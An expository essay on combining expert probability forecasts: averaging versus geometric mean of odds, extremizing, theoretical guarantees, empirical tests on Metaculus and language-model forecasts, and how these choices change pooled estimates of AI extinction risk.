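The natural remedy is to assume that information has diminishing returns, so that a new signal helps less when more of the others are already known, but the simplest form of this assumption isn't enough. Neyman and Roughgarden build a counterexample from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret so that any r people can reconstruct it but fewer than r learn nothing. They choose r at random from 1 to m. Averaged over r, each extra expert adds the same amount of information, so returns never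 increase. But unless r is 1, every individual expert reports the prior. No method can achieve a ratio above 1/m, the ratio achieved by picking an expert at random.

Their stronger condition, projective substitutes, concerns how well one group of experts can predict another group's belief, meaning the estimate its members would make if they shared all their signals. The condition holds if revealing any one expert's signal to both groups never increases the expected squared error of this prediction. It rules out XOR and secret sharing but allows every structure in which the quantity is a sum of independent pieces, each known to some subset of the experts.

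### Averaging, then extremizing

The table shows what methods can and can't guarantee under projective substitutes. The 0.556 limit comes from Neyman's thesis, and the other results from the joint paper.

| | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an expert at random | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Average the estimates | 0.706 | 0.336 |
| Upper limit for any method without the prior | 0.706 | 0.360 |
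| Average, then extremize from a known prior | 0.760 | 0.412 |
| Upper limit for any method with the prior | 0.760 | 0.556 |

Averaging does well because the experts' estimates either differ substantially, in which case the average is much better than a typical estimate, or are already considerably better than the prior. With five experts, averaging comes close to the limit for methods that don't use the prior. Methods that use the prior can exceed that limit.

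The extremized estimate is

> prior + d × (average − prior), with d = m(√(3m² − 3m + 1) − 2)/(m² − m − 1)

The factor d is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between two cases. The right factor is m if the quantity is the sum of m independent signals, one per expert, and 1 if all the experts have the same signal.

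The paper's leading example is a forecast of economic growth. The historical average is 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.33%. For three experts d is about 1.42, so the extremized estimate is about 0.64%.

Neyman also gives an example about rain. It rains on 30% of days, and two websites give tomorrow a 60% and a 70% chance of rain. The average, 65%, is 35 points above the 30% prior. Multiplying this gap by 1.29 gives about 45 points, so the final forecast is about 75%. If one website's evidence included all of the other's, the right forecast would be that website's own, 60% or 70%. If their evidence were independent given the outcome, the right forecast would be 89%.

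These theorems concern arithmetic averages and squared error, not the geometric mean of odds or extremized log-odds. They apply to a yes/no question only if we treat the answer as a number, 0 or 1, and the formula can then give impossible probabilities. If the websites had said 90% and 95%, the formula would give about a 111% chance of rain.

The upper limit of 0.556 for five experts holds even for someone who knows the full information structure but sees only the forecasts. In the structure behind this limit, the quantity is the sum of six independent pieces of news with equal variance. Each expert knows one private piece and the one piece that they all share, and reports the total of the two. Adding the reports counts the shared piece five times, while averaging them counts each private piece at only a fifth of its value. The best compromise, a third of the sum of the reports, achieves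 0.556.

Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, including Neyman, get around this limit in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) by also asking expert 1 to predict expert 2's report. Expert 1's best answer is the shared piece, since expert 1 knows nothing about expert 2's private piece and expects it to be zero. Subtracting that answer from each report reveals all the private pieces. They prove that, for sums of independent pieces in general, one well-chosen question per expert is enough to recover everything. With fewer questions than experts, the guaranteed share of the possible improvement is the number of questions divided by the number of experts. These results, too, are for real-valued quantities and squared error.

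### The unsolved version for probabilities

Neyman's thesis leaves open the case where the experts give probabilities and error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to the logarithmic score. Under that measure, a forecast above 100% is unacceptable. Neyman suggests generalized logarithmic pooling as a natural first guess but doesn't prove any guarantee for it.

A later paper, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026), addresses part of the question by studying a formula that combines two experts' probabilities on the log-odds scale. It measures regret, the extra expected squared error compared with someone who knows the information structure and sees both signals. If the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, the formula's worst-case regret is just under 0.0226, and no method can get below about 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust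 Forecast Aggregation* (2024) treats similar problems as a game between nature and the person pooling the forecasts, and uses an algorithm to search for the best method instead of studying a fixed formula.

Chen and colleagues also consider signals that are independent given some hidden condition, such as an atmospheric pattern, that makes the event more or less likely but doesn't determine whether it happens. This is closer to the coin of unknown bias. In this case their formula's worst-case regret is 0.0255, and no method can get below about 0.0234. With no restriction on the information structure, the best possible worst-case regret is 0.25, and always answering 50% achieves it.

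These results are evidence that working on the log-odds scale can be nearly optimal even under squared error. But they cover only two experts and don't use Kullback–Leibler divergence, so they leave Neyman's question open.

### When one expert is right and nobody knows which

So far, every expert has had genuine evidence. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a case where one expert's probability is calibrated and takes account of all the available information, while the other experts add nothing. We can't tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing the forecasts. Suppose there are two experts, one says 1% and the other says 10%, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The probability of the event is then ½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low.

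This follows from the rules of probability, so any dispute is about how often the assumptions hold. One commenter on the post imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average of these probabilities is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Someone responds that background knowledge about lotteries makes it obvious who is wrong, and gives a case with the same numbers in which the outlier is right. In that case, ten people estimate the chance that a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the sequence's length, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

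Another reply gives a model in which the forecasts give some indication of who knows more. Evidence about an event accumulates over time, and each expert sees it up to a random moment and reports a calibrated probability. The expert who stopped last knows everything the others do, so it would be best to copy that forecast, but nobody knows whose it is. However, later forecasts tend to be more extreme, and averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence. In the commenter's simulations, averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

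Logarithmic pooling does better here even though the experts' information overlaps about as much as it can. This fits poorly with the rule of thumb, which Frongillo and colleagues draw from earlier work, that linear pooling suits redundant information and logarithmic pooling suits independent sources.

An extreme probability isn't always a sign of knowledge, though. In another example from the post, two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. The other gives a particular sequence 10%, which is less extreme but amounts to claiming remarkable information about the coin. An expert's evidence is reflected in how far the forecast is from the prior, which here is about one in a million. The commenter's simulations start from a prior of 50%, so more extreme forecasts are also further from the prior.

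### Updating before or after pooling

Defenders of logarithmic pooling often cite external Bayesianity, the property that updating on new evidence gives the same result whether it is done before or after pooling. Bayes' rule adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds, so if the weights add to 1, the pooled log-odds change by that amount too. An extremized pool has the property only if the prior is updated along with the forecasts.

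Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property. The observation that doubled the odds of a hurricane hit led to a pooled forecast of 46.8% or 51.9%, depending on whether the update came before or after the averaging. Critics object that the weights should have changed, because the observation is also evidence about the models. It was more likely under the model that gave a 70% chance of a hit than under the one that gave a 10% chance.

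Suppose exactly one of the three models is right, and each is equally likely to be right. The probabilities they gave the observation are in the ratio 1.10 : 1.25 : 1.70, so their weights should change from a third each to about 27%, 31% and 42%. Their updated forecasts are 18.2%, 40% and 82.4%. The new weighted average is 51.9%, the same as the meteorologist gets by pooling first, so linear pooling is consistent when the weights are updated correctly.

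The same objection applies to logarithmic pooling. Its consistency depends on keeping the weights fixed after a new observation. But revising the weights can't be treated as a separate matter, because an observation that one expert anticipated better than another is evidence about which expert to trust. In some situations, though, the weights should stay fixed. In Neyman's normal model, the experts are all calibrated and the weights depend only on how their signals are related. A new observation that is independent of those signals, given the answer, changes the log-odds but not the weights. External Bayesianity is therefore a good reason to use logarithmic pooling when the experts are reliable and differ only in what they have seen, but a poor reason when the main uncertainty is which of them to believe.

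## Using the results on a single question such as AI extinction risk

We can learn how much evidence forecasters share, and how often one of them is badly wrong, only from real forecasts. Several people have therefore compared pooling methods on questions whose answers are now known, most of which resolved within months. Only some of the results from these tests and from the theorems apply to a one-time question such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

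### Tests on resolved questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. They assumed that individual forecasters are underconfident, so their method extremizes the average log-odds by a factor estimated from the data. It outperformed several common alternatives. The geometric mean of odds without extremizing did worse than their method but beat both the average probability and the median.

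The forecaster Simon M later compared methods on about 850 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median question had 78 forecasters. Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, adapted Simon M's code and ran it on 899 questions, with the results below. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower numbers are better throughout. The "recency" columns show results when people who updated their forecasts recently get more weight.

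| Method | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, recency weights | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized from a prior of 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.393 | 0.351 |
| The same, extremized from a prior of 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.377 | 0.340 |

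The methods rank in the same order in every column of the table. Logarithmic pooling beat linear pooling even under squared error, although linear pooling is the best choice for that score according to the max-min theorem. The results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the smallest gain on each question, while the table shows averages over many questions. Neyman has said that these results are fairly convincing, and that people shouldn't choose a pooling method based only on which score they will face.

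The reason for the advantage is less clear. Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, so it would do better with any underconfident crowd, even if it had no other advantage. Sevilla tested this by extremizing both averages, each by the factor that worked best for it. With recency weights, the log losses were then 0.350 for log-odds and 0.355 for probabilities, a gap of 0.005 compared with 0.022 originally. Most of the advantage on Metaculus therefore seems to have come from correcting underconfidence.

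That correction may not be needed in future. Simon M notes that by Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. Simon M also refitted the extremizing factor on the latest 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, the results were almost indistinguishable from those of the plain geometric mean of odds. The choice of weights also mattered more than the choice of formula. Switching from equal weights to recency weights cut the log loss of the geometric mean of odds by 0.040, while switching from the mean of probabilities to the geometric mean of odds, with equal weights, cut log loss by 0.029.

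Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied why the methods differ using four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Among untrained forecasters, a month before each question resolved, averaging probabilities reduced expected squared error by about 0.07 by canceling out noise, but added back about 0.02, partly because it pulled the forecast toward 50%. Averaging on the probit scale, which is closely related to log-odds, avoided almost all of this pull.

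A more elaborate Bayesian method, which extremizes away from an assumed prior, did best overall. But it did worse than the plain probit average when nearly all the forecasters had worked on the same team. The theory predicts this for forecasters who share most of their evidence.

Neither method is clearly better for combining language models' forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by 70 models and formed 1,121 pairs, each made up of two models weaker than the best one in their comparison group. Averaging the pair's probabilities matched or beat the best model on squared error for 6.2% of pairs, and averaging their log-odds did so for 4.6%. Log-odds did slightly better at coming within 5% of the best model's error, succeeding for 33.5% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for probabilities.

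Learning the weights from separate training questions raised the success rate of linear pooling from 6.2% to 28.1%, but raised that of logarithmic pooling only to 7.5%. The learned weights didn't have to add to 1, so they could also correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

When one system makes several forecasts of the same event, the formula for combining them seems to matter even less. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten forecasts had a squared error of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives a practical reason why averaging log-odds can still help. A run that crashes counts as a forecast of 50%, which has log-odds of zero. If four runs forecast 2% and a fifth crashes, the mean is 11.6%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 4.3%.

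Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between models' errors at 0.77 and estimates that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones (the usual formula for the variance of an average gives 1.2). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that many leading models' forecasts were highly correlated, and that Grok 4 was unusually valuable in a team because its forecasts were less correlated with the others. Agreement among several models is therefore a weak reason to extremize.

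### Sevilla's recommendations

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default because of the test results, because it is externally Bayesian, and because linear pooling gives almost the same result whether a forecast is 0.1% or 0.01%.

After *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* appeared, Sevilla tentatively added extremizing to the default. Sevilla applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to log-odds instead of real-valued estimates:

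> pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + d × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

Sevilla says the theorem is "not clearly applicable" to this formula and relies partly on the formula's performance on Metaculus, shown in the last two rows of the table. The 36% prior was the share of those same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. Neyman, who saw a draft, thought it would be better to optimize Kullback–Leibler divergence than the approximation ratio, and questioned what "prior" means for questions like these. Neyman advised getting the factor from data, with the theory as a guide.

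Sevilla also came to recommend exceptions to the default. If some forecasts are poorly calibrated outliers, Sevilla would remove them and take the geometric mean of odds of the rest, or use the median if there is no good way to identify them. If the forecasts rest on rival assumptions, Sevilla would average the probabilities, weighting each by how likely its assumption is. For example, someone might estimate when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from systems like today's language models, and again if it comes from emulations of human brains. Tammet and colleagues also derive this weighted average.

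The philosopher Toby Ord thinks such cases are common when people use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose someone can choose between a sure benefit of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth about 5. If the second expert's estimate falls to 0.0000001%, someone using the geometric mean of odds would refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000. Ord finds this absurd when the first expert still says 10%.

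Others replied that calibrated experts would almost never disagree by that much unless one of them knew something decisive. Ord answered that scientists do report such numbers, because they calculate a probability such as 10⁻¹² from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The dispute is about where tiny probabilities come from, and there is no track record on extinction that could settle it.

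### Five forecasts of one event

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The table shows how the pooled forecast changes if one of them revises their estimate.

| Method | Original forecasts | Lowest falls to 0.0001% | Highest rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

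The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, while the geometric mean of odds drops sharply when the lowest forecast does. Raising the highest forecast or lowering the lowest doesn't change the median.

The max-min guarantee applies here because it holds separately for every question and requires no track record. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 3.5% beats the five forecasters' average score by 0.137 whether or not extinction happens. The mean forecast of 13.2% beats that average by 1.477 if extinction happens but by only 0.030 if it doesn't. Someone who already thinks the risk is above about 7.4% should expect the mean to score better. The median has no such guarantee. If three people say 1%, 1% and 50% and the event happens, the median scores worse than they do on average.

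But the guarantee doesn't help in deciding whether to believe the lowest forecaster. When that forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.137 to 0.163. The gain depends only on how much the forecasters disagree, so it would rise by the same amount if the new number were a typing error. Removing the lowest forecast gives a geometric mean of odds of 8.1%, and removing both the lowest and the highest gives 3.7%. The choice of which forecasts to include matters at least as much as some of the differences between formulas.

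Extremizing also requires a prior. With five forecasters, the factor is about 1.53. Applied to the original 3.5%, Sevilla's formula gives the following.

| Prior | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

A lower prior gives a higher answer. On Metaculus, Sevilla could use the share of past questions that resolved "yes" as the prior. Human extinction has no comparable record, and a prior of 50% would mean that someone who knew nothing about AI should think extinction as likely as survival. One reader of Sevilla's work suggested asking well-calibrated non-experts for a forecast and using it as the prior for the experts. This would provide a prior, but nobody could check the non-experts' calibration on extinction either.

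The same problem affects weights learned from past accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues distinguish methods that work on an isolated question from those that need past results, and learned weights need past results. Borrowing weights from the forecasters' record on elections or wars means assuming that skill at predicting events a few months away carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. It is also unknown how much evidence the forecasters share. People who study AI risk tend to read the same arguments, which is a reason to extremize less.

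The tests on ordinary questions also don't show that very low forecasts should have as much influence as logarithmic pooling gives them. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the tournament's organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. In their analysis of the project's forecasts, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Simon M's code for Metaculus handles only probabilities from 1% to 99%. Logarithmic pooling's success in that range is little evidence about whether to treat 0.1% and 0.0001% differently.

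Tiny probabilities can also reflect how the question was asked. In one survey of the general public, the median estimate of an existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed the wording and the example probabilities. Experts may be less suggestible, but even a much smaller effect could move a geometric mean of odds considerably.

### How researchers have combined estimates of AI risk

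Most surveys report a median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These are not estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

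The two figures are conditional on mutually exclusive scenarios, so someone who wants a single number should average them, weighting each by the probability of its scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the average would be 6%. The geometric mean of odds would give 4.5%, which is too low for someone who accepts both conditional forecasts.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so there was no tiny forecast to pull down a geometric mean of odds. Most of the difference between the two medians probably comes from who answered and what they were asked. A pooling formula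 can't correct for a sample of people who chose their careers because they were worried about the risk.

The choice of formula makes a much bigger difference in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked domain experts and people with excellent forecasting records about extinction by 2100. One reanalysis converted each participant's forecast of extinction from AI into a constant yearly risk, then pooled the results. The last column below compounds each pooled yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

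| Method | Yearly risk | Compounded to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. The compounded figures also depend on converting the forecasts to yearly risks before pooling. Averaging the participants' forecasts for the whole period would give a mean below 8.9%, because yearly risk rises faster than total risk as the total approaches 100%.

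These figures leave out seven participants who answered exactly zero. Including them would make the geometric mean of odds zero, while the mean would barely change. The lowest of the 156 nonzero forecasts was about one in 100 billion for the whole period. In a group this large, raising it to the median would increase the pooled odds by only about 14%, so the low result doesn't come from one eccentric answer. About one in twenty of the nonzero forecasts was below one in a million, and how far to trust the result depends heavily on whether people who give such answers know something that the others don't.

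A similar dispute arose over a 2022 model of AI risk by the analyst Froolow. The model broke the risk into a chain of steps. Each of its many runs drew a probability for each step from survey answers and multiplied them together. The headline figure, about 1.6%, was the geometric mean of the odds from all the runs. Critics said it should have been the mean probability, 9.7%. They are right if each run represents a way the world might be, since the overall risk is then the average across those possibilities. Defenders replied that the inputs were a survey of opinion, for which the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default.

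Another critic thought the more serious problem was that the model drew the probability of each step independently. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each step 10%. Their estimates of the total risk are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Independent draws also pair the pessimist's answer on one step with the optimist's on the other, which lowers the mean to 25%. The critic proposed calculating each person's total risk first and then pooling the totals, which still requires choosing a pooling formula. Neyman commented on several of these general debates about pooling but does not appear to have said publicly which formula to use for extinction from AI.
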